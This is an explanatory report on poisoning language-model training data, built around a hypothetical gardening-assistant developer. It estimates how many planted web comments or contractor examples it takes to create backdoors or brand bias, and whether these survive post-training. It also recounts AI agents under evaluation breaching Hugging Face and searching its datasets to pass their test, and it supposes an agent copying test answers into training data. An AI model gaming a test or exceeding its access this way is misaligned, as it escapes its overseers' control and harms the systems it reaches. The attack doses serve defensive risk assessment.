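Most of Fernhill's text comes from ordinary websites, and many of these let readers add comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training set. They multiplied three probabilities:

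P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page),

where each probability assumes success at the step before.

They looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl and found them on 3.4 per cent. In the saved copies of those pages, they replaced existing comments with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the software that extracts readable text. It kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments. They then applied the filters that the Olmo 3 team had used. Rules on length, repetition and similar features passed 28.8 per cent of the pages, the English-language filters passed 40.4 per cent of the remainder, and a quality classifier passed 47.1 per cent of what was left. Together the filters kept 5.5 per cent, so the overall estimate is

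0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent.

The low survival rate is weak evidence that the filters recognise poison, because pages with their original comments survived at a rate that was not significantly different, 7.2 per cent. Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but survival did not improve significantly. This is probably because the filters score whole pages, so a long, well-written article on pruning passes even with a bad comment, and a poor page fails whatever the comment contains.

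If an attacker wants *n* poisoned documents in the final corpus and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the expected number of pages to try is *n*/*p*. For 250 documents, which one experiment found to be enough to plant a backdoor, this gives

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages.

Most of those pages have no comment section, and only 3.4 per cent of them, about 6,500, would receive a comment. An attacker who could identify suitable pages in advance would therefore have far less work than one who tried every page.

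Other factors make the attack harder. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that only about 23 per cent of pages with comment sections accepted posts from people without an account, so an attacker unwilling to create accounts would have to try about 840,000 pages. The 23 per cent is approximate because the count covers 372,883 comment pages, twice the number of pages in the main sample, and so must come from a different scan. The researchers tested posting only on private copies of websites, which had no moderators and only the default spam protection. A real comment can also enter the training data only if the crawler returns to the page after the attacker posts it, a step the simulation skipped.

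If Fernhill trains on only a random share *s* of the pages that pass its filters, the attacker must try *n*/(*p* × *s*) pages. With *s* at one tenth, 250 surviving documents would require about 1.9 million pages and 65,000 comments. An attacker who planned for the full crawl and tried only 190,000 pages would get about 25 documents into Fernhill's corpus. Poisoned documents would still make up the same proportion of the corpus, so sampling helps only to the extent that their number matters more than their proportion.

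Relying on consensus, the usual advice for crawled data, may fail against this attack. NSA and its partners recommend, for example, trusting an image and caption only when the pair appears on many different websites. This works against someone who buys a few lapsed domains. But someone who posts the same claim under thousands of articles creates the appearance of consensus, so Fernhill would have to establish that the comments had independent authors.

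A more direct control is to separate comments from articles during text extraction, then discard the comments or filter them more strictly. Graf and colleagues suggest this, as well as giving less weight to pages that accept anonymous posts and comparing copies of a page from successive crawls. Much practical advice about pruning appears in replies to other gardeners, and a gardening assistant would lose it if all comments were discarded, so strict filtering is probably the better choice for Fernhill.

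### Why advertisements failed, and what rewriting removes

Buying advertisements on other people's pages seems unlikely to get an attacker's text into the crawl. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in the crawl and found no text advertisements. Nearly 93 per cent of the slots were empty placeholders. An advertisement normally appears when a visitor's browser runs a program that auctions the slot, and Common Crawl saves pages without running such programs.

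Some other crawlers run the scripts that fill advertising slots, so the researchers loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most slots filled, but usually with a separate document inside a frame, which the browser keeps apart from the page's own text. About 5.6 per cent contained text in the page itself. The text the researchers inspected consisted of Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray program code, and none came from an advertiser. Fernhill can therefore give auctioned advertisements a low priority. The study did not cover sponsored articles, which publishers agree to run as ordinary text, so those remain a possible route for attackers.

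Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages before training, to improve the writing. Graf and colleagues tested whether four kinds of poison would survive rephrasing by having GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, paraphrase poisoned pages one paragraph at a time. Poison made of random characters, meant to make a model answer with gibberish, survived in 1.2 per cent of documents, and poison meant to make a model repeat its instructions survived in 1.0 per cent. For poison meant to make a model comply with harmful requests, the harmful answer survived in 70 per cent of documents, but the trigger survived in only 6.7 per cent. False claims that one product was better than another survived in 65.3 per cent.

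This pattern makes sense because a good paraphrase drops strange strings and keeps the meaning. Rewriting should weaken backdoors that depend on a meaningless trigger, but it offers much less protection against a false claim about a competitor's fungicide, the kind of poison a gardening company might have most reason to fear.

### Contractors, users and staff

The people who wrote the 52,000 purchased examples did not need to trick anyone to get their text into the training data. If the contracting firm divided the work equally among 100 writers, each wrote 520 examples, or 1 per cent of the set. An attacker would need 2.6 million documents to reach the same share of Fernhill's web text. A dishonest writer also spends nothing, since Fernhill pays for the work.

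Fernhill can ask the firm to record who wrote each example, limit how many any one person contributes, and have a second person answer a sample of the same questions. NSA and its partners recommend that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision. If Fernhill then discovers a bad answer, the signatures would help it find the rest of that writer's work. If the firm can't say who wrote what, Fernhill should treat the whole set as the work of one unknown person.

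After release, attackers may also be able to change the training data through user feedback. If Fernhill later trains on customers' ratings, a fungicide maker could open many accounts and mark down every answer that recommends a rival's product, for little more than the cost of the accounts. Limiting each account's influence would make this more expensive, and holding new feedback for review would give Fernhill time to notice a sudden run of similar ratings.

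Fernhill's own engineers have the widest reach, because anyone who can write to its storage could alter all 260 million documents. An engineer could also leave the documents alone and make a small change to the filtering program, so that it admits every page from a favoured site or drops every page that criticises it. A careless change could do the same, so Booth and colleagues are right to include misconfigured pipelines among the threats. They recommend giving people and programs only the access to training pipelines that they need, which is called the principle of least privilege, and monitoring activity in the pipelines continuously. Fernhill could also require a second engineer to approve changes to filters, which are short enough for a person to read.

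### Dataset hubs and automated agents

A developer who downloads a dataset from a hub depends on the hub's security as well as the dataset's author. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of models and datasets. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* explains that they got in partly through a dataset that exploited a weakness in the platform to run malicious code on the company's servers, which provided a route to internal systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 production systems.

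Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for material that would help them pass ExploitGym, the test OpenAI had set them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirmed unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

The incident is therefore evidence that intruders could reach hosted data, but so far not that they poisoned it. Hugging Face also found no unauthorised changes in the software it released and no writes to databases from the machines it examined. Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that these findings are limited, since the absence of a tampered release does not prove that the agents lacked the access to make one. The sensible response for Fernhill is to count the hub among the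 parties that can change its data and to check that later downloads match the version it first examined.

The breach also matters to developers who use agents inside their own systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until a week after it happened. If Fernhill lets an agent clean its purchased examples overnight, a similar delay would give the agent time to alter all 52,000 and Fernhill time to train on the result. Even without a malicious instruction, an agent rewarded for raising a test score could copy the test answers into the training data.

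Fernhill can limit the damage by letting the agent read the original file but write only to a separate copy. An engineer then compares the copy with the original before training. Monitoring under PO.5.3 should cover the agent as well as the staff, and should raise an alert if the agent edits far more examples than its task requires.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Documented attacks on the training data of large models are scarce. Carlini and colleagues searched for signs that anyone had already used lapsed domains for poisoning by looking for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. Among the CC-3M domains hosting more than ten pictures, they found one. Its new owner was a speculator who answered every request for a picture with an advertisement. Anyone who downloaded the collection would have received advertisements under the old captions, but nobody seems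 to have intended to influence a model.

The same search found nothing malicious in LAION-400M. However, about 183 million pictures had changed since the original release, and the researchers could inspect only a sample of the domains, so they could easily have missed a small, careful attack among the harmless changes.

Artists have openly tried to corrupt training data. The thesis *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) describes a protest on ArtStation, a site where artists show their work, in which users uploaded pictures reading "NoAI" to taint the data of future image generators. It cites the protest as a sign that targeted poisoning is no longer academic conjecture. The protest is good evidence of motive and of how easily a crowd can organise, but it does not show an effect on training. That would require evidence that a developer collected the pictures, that they survived filtering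 and that they changed the resulting model's behaviour.

Propaganda sites aimed at chatbots need the same care, because a chatbot that repeats a false claim may have learned it in training or found it through a live web search while composing the answer. If the chatbot links to the propaganda site, that is evidence of an effect through search, but it doesn't show whether the site affected the training data. A tester can begin to separate the two by switching search off and asking again. If the claim persists, the model probably learned it in training, though perhaps from another site that carried the same story. Finding the propaganda site's pages in the training corpus, or comparing the model with one trained without them, would give stronger evidence that the model learned the claim from that site.

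Fernhill can remove a site from search results in minutes, but removing what a model has learned may require retraining. If Fernhill adds live search to its assistant, strangers will be able to influence its answers without changing its training data. Booth and colleagues suggest that developers consider repeating their risk modelling for later versions of a model, and adding live search would be a good time to do so.

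## Estimating how much poisoned data does harm

Fernhill now has a list of routes into its training data, but to rank them it must estimate the dose, meaning how many poisoned documents or examples it takes to change a model's behaviour. A route that delivers 500 poisoned documents may be the most urgent item on the list if harm begins at 250, but it hardly matters if harm begins at 250,000.

### From percentages to counts

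Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, Zhang and colleagues assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1 per cent of the pretraining corpus, which for Fernhill would be 260,000 documents. Developers train larger models on more text (a common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter), so if an attack needs a fixed percentage, the attacker must poison more documents as models grow, and the largest models would be the safest.

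Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean text. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions into the training data for each of these eight set-ups and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

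The planted behaviour was simple. After a trigger phrase the model should produce gibberish, and otherwise it should write normally. The researchers measured success by perplexity, a standard score for how unpredictable a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × the sum of ln *p* over all *N* tokens),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Sensible prose scores low and gibberish scores high. The researchers compared what each model wrote with and without the trigger on 300 test passages, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success because the text had visibly broken down by then.

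With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. Those documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The attack failed with 100 documents. The threshold for this behaviour therefore lies between 100 and 250 documents, but the researchers didn't test any numbers in that range.

The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest ones, but larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have hidden some effect of dilution. The runs that varied the amount of data at a single model size are a better test, and in those runs a fourfold increase in clean text made little difference.

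A likely reason is that clean documents almost never contain the trigger phrase. Each poisoned document trains the model to produce gibberish after the phrase, and millions of pages without the phrase don't train it to respond differently.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different behaviour, in which the trigger makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a halfway point and varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1 to 5 per cent. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, and somewhat on how they were spread across batches. Training adjusts the parameters once after each batch, and the attack needed more poisoned examples when they were concentrated in the same batches. The researchers suspect that the number of separate adjustments matters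 as well as the number of examples.

At the highest poison density, when every example in a batch was poisoned, it took about four batches, or some 4,100 examples, to establish the language switch in Pythia. This was true whether the model had previously seen 35,000 clean batches or 142,000. The figure of 250 therefore applies only to one behaviour and one way of spreading the poison, but the amount of clean data seems to have little effect on how much poison is needed in other cases too.

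Fernhill's corpus is the same size as the largest one in the experiment, so the result applies to it fairly directly. A frontier developer has to extrapolate. JoyAI-LLM Flash, for instance, was trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, about 80 times the largest amount tested. Souly and colleagues also caution that they studied only a narrow set of behaviours and did not put their models through realistic post-training, and that more complex behaviours may need more poisoned data.

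### Fewer than a hundred examples in fine-tuning

The same researchers then poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Because the model stayed the same, this result is stronger evidence than the pretraining runs that adding clean data does not dilute the poison's effect.

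The researchers repeated the test with the language switch on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The attack success rate passed 80 per cent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the set held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the parameters, mattered much more than the size of the set. In sets of 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 at the highest learning rate tested to 90 at the lowest.

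A formula fitted to the GPT-3.5 Turbo results shows how weak dilution is. For *k* poisoned examples in a set of *n*,

attack success rate ≈ (2/*n*)^(0.9^*k*).

As *k* grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and the success rate approaches 100 per cent. Under the formula, reaching 80 per cent success takes only about a sixth more poisoned examples when *n* rises from 1,000 to 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same points, so this one summarises the results and should not be used to predict them elsewhere.

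### Slanted claims without a trigger

An attacker who wants to disparage a competitor's fungicide needs no trigger. Clean pages about fungicides may contradict the claim, so dilution might work better here than against attacks that use one. Graf and colleagues provide some evidence on this in the second half of their study of planted comments. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text favouring one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. For each pair of brands, they repeated 40 short questions and answers until these made up 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1 per cent of the training tokens. They then measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the chosen brand than to the same statement with the names swapped.

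They fixed the percentage of poisoned data, so their larger models were trained on more poisoned text as well as more clean text. But they trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a reader can calculate the number of poisoned tokens and sort the results by it.

| Poisoned tokens (approximate) | Model size (parameters) | Share of training tokens | Shift towards the favoured brand (percentage points) |
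|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 |
| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 |

Models trained on similar numbers of poisoned tokens shifted by similar amounts, even when the percentages of poisoned data differed tenfold. The fit is imperfect, since a 150-million-parameter model with about 600,000 poisoned tokens shifted by 16.0 points, and model size was not held constant. Still, the token count predicts these results better than the percentage does. The effect levels off at around 20 points, so an attacker gains little by going beyond a few million poisoned tokens.

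A shift of 11 points takes more poisoned texts than the gibberish backdoor does, but not more tokens. If a planted comment is about 50 tokens long, the shift takes between 5,000 and 6,000 comments in the final corpus.

### Adding clean data during training

NSA and its partners recommend adding clean data, for example by generating slight variations of existing examples, so that clean examples outnumber poisoned ones and the model "forgets" the poison. They say this works only during training and only when there are few poisoned examples.

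Just 250 poisoned documents among 260 million were enough to create a backdoor, so the advice looks wrong for backdoors. It may still help when clean examples bear directly on the poisoned ones. Correctly labelled photographs of blighted leaves should weaken the effect of a few mislabelled ones, and accurate pages about a fungicide should do more against a false claim about it than another million pages about roses. However, few developers will know which subject an attacker has chosen, so few can choose clean data to match.

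Adding data can also make poisoning worse. A developer that generates variations of every example in a set also generates variations of the poisoned ones. Extra text from the open web includes more pages where someone could have planted poisoned text. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because the attacker has more places to plant documents and doesn't need to plant more of them. That holds for a corpus that grows by crawling more of the web, but less so for one that grows by licensing books.

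Training on a random tenth of the filtered pages, as considered earlier, would leave an attacker who had not expected it with about 25 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that failed. But Fernhill would then have to find replacement text or accept a weaker model.

### Clean training afterwards

Clean data seems to weaken a backdoor more when it comes after the last poisoned example than when it is mixed in with the poison. When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text alone for at least 1,700 batches, or about 3.6 billion tokens, the German backdoor slowly weakened. In the fine-tuning experiments with Llama, 100,000 clean examples brought the attack's success rate close to zero when they followed the poison, but made little difference when mixed in with it. The order probably matters because new poisoned examples in a mixture keep reinforcing the link between the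 trigger and the behavior.

Three backdoors that all worked almost every time at the start faded at different speeds during clean pretraining, depending on how the researchers had spread the poison, and the researchers found no rule that explained the differences. A backdoor learned from concentrated poison sometimes also activated on phrases that merely resembled the trigger, which might have made it easier to detect. Training on clean text quickly stopped these false activations but weakened the response to the real trigger slowly. A short period of clean training could therefore leave a backdoor that still works and is harder to notice.

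This defence requires a final stage of training on data the developer has good reason to trust. The developer also has to decide when to stop, which is difficult because nobody can measure a backdoor's decay without knowing its trigger.

### What survives post-training

Every commercial model goes through a later stage of this kind in post-training. If that stage removed the effects of whatever an attacker had put on the web, a small amount of poisoned data in pretraining would matter much less.

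Early evidence was mixed on whether later training removes backdoors. Souly and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors producing gibberish survived both fine-tuning and preference training, while backdoors that disabled refusals mostly did not. In a small test, Souly's team fine-tuned its German-speaking models on German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30 per cent, and for Pythia the training cut it almost to zero. But these examples targeted exactly the behaviour the researchers had planted, which a real developer would seldom know.

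In the brand experiment, Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their models on clean chat and safety examples. At the highest dose of poisoned data, this reduced the shift from 18.6 points to 7.4 in the 65-million-parameter model, leaving about 40 per cent of the effect, and from 19.0 points to 2.6 in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. When the planted text had no labels marking it as a question and answer, no shift remained in the largest model. This evidence suggests that fine-tuning removes more of the effect from larger models. However, with 20 test statements for each pair of brands, a remaining shift of two or three points is hard to tell from noise.

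Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent was poison, and turned each into an agent that carries out requests by issuing commands to a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program of the attacker's choice. Post-training used only clean data and consisted of fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, then reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could mark.

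One version of the trigger was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was a company's name in a file path, which the victim's own request might contain. After all post-training, the file-path trigger worked on 92.7 per cent of test requests for the 4-billion-parameter model, 51.9 per cent for the middle size and 13.1 per cent for the smallest. The rare string worked on 10.5, 4.0 and 2.1 per cent, respectively.

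These percentages count a request as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. On a single attempt, the largest model did so 50.9 per cent of the time with the file path and 1.8 per cent with the rare string. If every request had the same chance *q* of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be

1 − (1 − *q*)^32,

which for *q* = 1.8 per cent comes to 44 per cent. The measured figure was 10.5 per cent, so the rare string must have worked fairly often on a minority of requests and hardly ever on the rest. Counting 32 attempts is reasonable for an agent that many people use every day, but the single-attempt figures are the ones to compare with other studies.

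Fine-tuning made this backdoor more effective. The 4-billion-parameter model responded to the file-path trigger on 30.2 per cent of requests before post-training and 92.0 per cent after fine-tuning, apparently because fine-tuning had taught it the format in which agents receive requests and give commands. DPO and reinforcement learning left the figure almost unchanged. A developer who tested only the pretrained model would have underestimated the danger.

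The 0.1 per cent dose was large, at about 500,000 poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller doses with the rare string. At 50,000 documents the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on 0.8 per cent of requests within 32 attempts, and at 2,500 documents on 1.4 per cent. The higher rate at the smaller dose is probably chance, since they trained only one model at each dose. They did not try smaller doses with the file-path trigger, so nobody knows how many documents the more dangerous version needs. Their abstract puts the 92 per cent figure beside the result for the lowest dose, so readers can easily miss that the two come from different triggers.

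### Poison in two stages

An attacker may also reach post-training data. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), Sanderson, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught them to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2 per cent of the refusals, or 90 examples, made the models comply with over 90 per cent of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Subsequent DPO or reinforcement learning on clean data reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, clean DPO removed the effect of even 180 poisoned examples.

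The result changed when the preference data was poisoned too. With about 22 poisoned fine-tuning examples and 1 per cent of the preference pairs reversed, the same model complied every time. With 1.5 per cent of the pairs reversed and no poisoned fine-tuning, it complied 92.8 per cent of the time. The researchers treat these as equal amounts of poison, but they add percentages of two different datasets, so the comparison can't show that splitting the poison between them requires less of it. With a separate reward model, poisoning 5 per cent of its data had almost no effect alone, but often succeeded in larger models that had also been trained on poisoned fine-tuning examples. Data from two suppliers could therefore pass separate tests and still compromise a model trained on both.

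Sanderson and colleagues offer weak evidence for their conclusion that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it. In their successful two-stage attacks, no clean stage separated the poisoned fine-tuning from the poisoned preference training that followed. When they inserted clean DPO before training with a poisoned reward model, the backdoor did not return.

### Why the results disagree

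Clean DPO removed the backdoor in Sanderson and colleagues' models but not in Hu and colleagues' agents, although both teams drew their preference data from the same public collection, which teaches models to avoid harmful answers. The difference may be due to what each team planted. Sanderson's team planted compliance with harmful requests, which this data trains against, while Hu's planted a computer command, which the data hardly addresses. Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since safety training opposes a disabled refusal but has no bearing on gibberish after a strange phrase. Souly's test with German questions fits it too. The explanation is plausible but unproven, because the doses also differed enormously, at 180 examples or fewer compared with half a million documents.

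It does not account for the brand preferences, which faded although the fine-tuning data probably contained little about cars or aircraft. One reason may be that Graf and colleagues looked for a general preference in ordinary questions, where everything else the model has learned also affects the answer, while Hu and colleagues looked for a specific response to a trigger. The poison also differed in variety, and forty short texts repeated many times may have a weaker effect than documents on thousands of topics. Hu's team found that the form of the poison mattered too. Documents stating the planted rule in ordinary prose far outperformed imitation conversations, by 92.7 to 3.2 per cent with the file-path trigger.

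The two teams also scaled their models differently. Graf's larger models received more poison and more clean text, while Hu's models all received the same 100 billion tokens, so it is unsafe to conclude from either study that size itself protects or endangers a model. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), an older experiment on backdoors planted through fine-tuning, also found more persistence in larger models, but no published comparison settles the question for pretraining at commercial scale. Hu's team credits Souly and colleagues with showing that small doses survive fine-tuning and DPO, but Souly's team expressly says it did not test this.

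### Working assumptions about dose

The table gives doses that a risk assessor could reasonably plan for. Most are counts rather than percentages, because counts better predicted whether an attack succeeded in the experiments above. Percentage did matter in Phantom Transfer, an attack covered in the section on screening.

| Stage and attacker's aim | Dose to assume | Effect of clean training afterwards |
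|---|---|---|
| Pretraining: gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents, regardless of corpus size | Survived at 0.1% of the data; untested at 250 documents |
| Pretraining: slanted claims about a product | Several thousand short comments | Mostly faded in models of about a billion parameters |
| Pretraining: a harmful action by an agent | Minimum unknown; 500,000 documents worked, 2,500 rarely did | Survived every stage |
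| Pretraining: disabled refusals | Minimum unknown | Mostly removed |
| Fine-tuning, with no later stage | 20 to 90 examples | None takes place |
| Fine-tuning: disabled refusals, then clean preference training | More than 180 examples, if it works at all | Removed |
| Preference data used in DPO | 1 to 2% of pairs, and less clean-up if fine-tuning data is also poisoned | Little tested |

This puts the contracted writers at the top of Fernhill's list. Each of the 100 writers supplies 520 examples, and a backdoor might take 90 or fewer. To keep every writer below 50 examples, Fernhill would need more than 1,000 writers, so a limit on individual contributions can't be its only control. Clean preference training afterwards would help against a writer who wanted the assistant to answer dangerous questions, but would probably help less against one who wanted it to recommend a particular fungicide,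 because ordinary safety data doesn't train a model to avoid such recommendations.

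## Recording where training data came from

Fernhill needs a record of who wrote each example so that, if one of its 100 contracted writers turns out to be dishonest, it can withdraw that writer's examples and keep the rest. Tasks PW.3.2 and PW.4.4 in SP 800-218A call for tracking and verifying provenance, but SP 800-218A does not specify what a record should contain. Other tasks recommend tracking versions of the tools that collect and transform data, and give attestations of a dataset's provenance as an example of evidence that a developer followed secure practices.

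### Two sample records

The table shows what Fernhill might record for one writer's purchased examples and for one website in its crawled text.

| Field | Purchased examples | Crawled domain |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | 520 questions and answers on gardening | 212 pages of pruning advice |
| Source | Writer 37 of 100; the contracting firm holds the name | A hobbyist's site, listed by domain name |
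| Written | 2 to 27 March 2026 | Unknown; the pages carry dates that nobody has checked |
| Collected | 3 April 2026, when the firm delivered the file | 7 to 20 August 2026, with an exact time for each page |
| Collector | A named engineer at Fernhill | Common Crawl; Fernhill downloaded the archive on 2 September |
| Licence | The contract transfers copyright to Fernhill | None stated on the site |
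| Transformations | The firm corrected spelling; Fernhill changed the file format | Text extraction, filtering and removal of duplicates, with the version of each program |
| Others who could add text | The firm's editors | Anyone, through comments that need no account |
| Unknown | Whether the writer copied answers or used a language model | Who owns the domain, whether it has changed hands, who wrote the comments |
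| Basis for these entries | The firm's word up to delivery, Fernhill's logs afterwards | Common Crawl's log for addresses and times, Fernhill's logs for later steps |

The last row is easy to leave out, but an investigator can use it to see which entries to doubt. If the firm mixed up its writers, the record for writer 37 is wrong, however carefully Fernhill stored it. The entry for transformations should also list any language model that filtered or rewrote the text, since that model influenced what Fernhill's own model learned.

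An entry of "unknown" should mean that somebody looked for the data's origin and could not find it, whereas a blank might mean only that nobody looked. Some sources for *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a collection of harmful add-ons for AI agents, mixed add-ons found in the wild with generated ones without labelling which were which. Its compilers marked 3,944 of 8,414 malicious records "mixed_unresolved" instead of guessing from file names or similar content. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cautions that a language model used to fill such gaps may invent an origin or confirm what the developer already believes.

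To verify a supplier's records under PW.4.4, Fernhill can take a random sample and trace each entry back to its claimed source. If a share *f* of the records is false, the chance that *n* checks find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

With 60 checks, Fernhill has a 95 per cent chance of finding a false record if 5 per cent of records are false, but only a 45 per cent chance if 1 per cent are. Sampling is therefore good at detecting careless record-keeping but poor at catching a single dishonest writer among a hundred.

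### Records for datasets, domains and documents

A record can cover a whole dataset, a website or a single document. Tracking smaller units takes more resources but lets a developer remove less data after an incident. The estimates below assume 500 bytes per record and about 53 pages per host, the average in Common Crawl's August archive.

| Unit | Records for Fernhill's web text | Storage | What Fernhill can isolate |
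|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | One for each archive | Negligible | A whole archive |
| Domain | About 5 million | 2.5 GB | Every page from one site |
| Document | 260 million | 130 GB | One page |

Fernhill's 260 billion tokens would take up 520 GB at two bytes each, so document records would add a quarter to that. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) reports a close figure for a program that keeps authors' names attached to training records. On 219,555 pages of Chinese Wikipedia with about 480,000 contributors, the records added 23 per cent to the size of the processed data and slowed processing by 2 or 4 per cent, depending on the software that prepared the data. Smaller runs on the same material slowed by up to 19 per cent. One run on Linux source code slowed by 41 per cent, because small files are quick to process and record-keeping takes up more of the total time.

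Xue also calculated how much extra data a developer would have to delete if it kept only a dataset-level record. In a sample of 10,000 pages, one contributor had worked on 99, so deleting the whole dataset to remove that person's work would destroy 101 times as much as necessary. For a bot that had edited 7,953 pages, the figure was 1.3. Both figures describe whole-dataset deletion, applied to two different contributors, although the paper's abstract presents them as an improvement "from 101× to 1.3×". Detailed records save the most data when the person being removed contributed little, as is likely with someone who planted 250 documents.

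Fernhill has to start early because the usual software discards authors' names when it converts text to tokens, and Xue's program can't add the names to an existing dataset. The program also records only the original source and the final output, so Fernhill would need a separate log of the steps in between.

The way the program repairs broken links between records and their sources is also a security risk. The program identifies each record by a hash of its text, so any edit breaks the link. To repair it, the program looks for an old record with a similar meaning and copies that record's origin. In a test with a mixture of edited, deleted and new lines, this method and exact matching together recovered 96 to 98 per cent of the links. But if an intruder changed "never spray near ponds" to "always spray near ponds", the altered passage might be similar enough for the program to give it the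 original's trusted origin. Fernhill should investigate broken links before repairing them.

A sensible arrangement stores shared facts once, in the record for the dataset or domain, and gives each document only its address, collection time, hash and a pointer to the shared record. The 52,000 purchased examples can each have a full record, since together these would take up only about 26 MB.

### Formats for sharing records

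A developer that passes data on needs to record the data's origin in a format the recipient can read. The oldest such format is a document written for people. Datasheets cover a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance, and data cards, which researchers at Google proposed in 2022, serve a similar purpose. Mahari, Chen and colleagues point out in *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) that a developer that combines hundreds of datasets can't easily combine hundreds of these documents. They built a tool that generates a structured summary, more like a bibliography, which developers can search and combine with other summaries.

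PS.3.2 mentions another option, the software bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of a product's components. The two main formats, CycloneDX from OWASP and SPDX from the Linux Foundation, now have fields for datasets. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has published standards for data exchanged between businesses. Content credentials apply to individual media files and follow a specification from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA).

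| Format | What it can express about origin | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Data card | Anything the author chooses to write, including doubts | Common on Hugging Face, in varying detail |
| CycloneDX, from version 1.5 | Supplier, owner, licence, sensitivity, hashes and links to models | Established for software; use for datasets is unclear |
| SPDX 3 | Originator, collection method, preprocessing, known bias and which model trained on the data | Earlier versions established for software; use for datasets is unclear |
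| Data & Trust Alliance standards | Issuer, original source, dates, place and method of generation, licence and consent | American Express, IBM, Pfizer and Walmart were among the companies that helped write them |
| Content credentials (C2PA) | The camera or program that made a file, and later edits, under a signature | Adobe's software, some cameras and some image generators |

SPDX has a standard value meaning that the author makes no claim about a field. This is useful for PW.3.2 because a recipient can distinguish a deliberate "unknown" from an omission. Both bill-of-materials formats are widely used for software, but this is weak evidence that they are used for data, because a company can list every program library in a product and leave the dataset fields empty.

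Content credentials would help Fernhill only if it added photographs, and then mainly with pictures it commissioned. Most pictures on the web have no credentials, and many websites strip them when a user uploads a file, so accepting only pictures with credentials would exclude many sound ones. NSA and its partners also recommend storing a cropped or resized picture as a new entry and documenting the change, so that the record still matches the picture used in training.

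Fernhill could keep its document records in its own database, export a dataset summary in SPDX or CycloneDX, and use a data card to explain anything that does not fit those formats' fields. It may soon also be able to use the dataset template in a proposed draft standard from September 2025, which *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) draws on.

### How good existing records are

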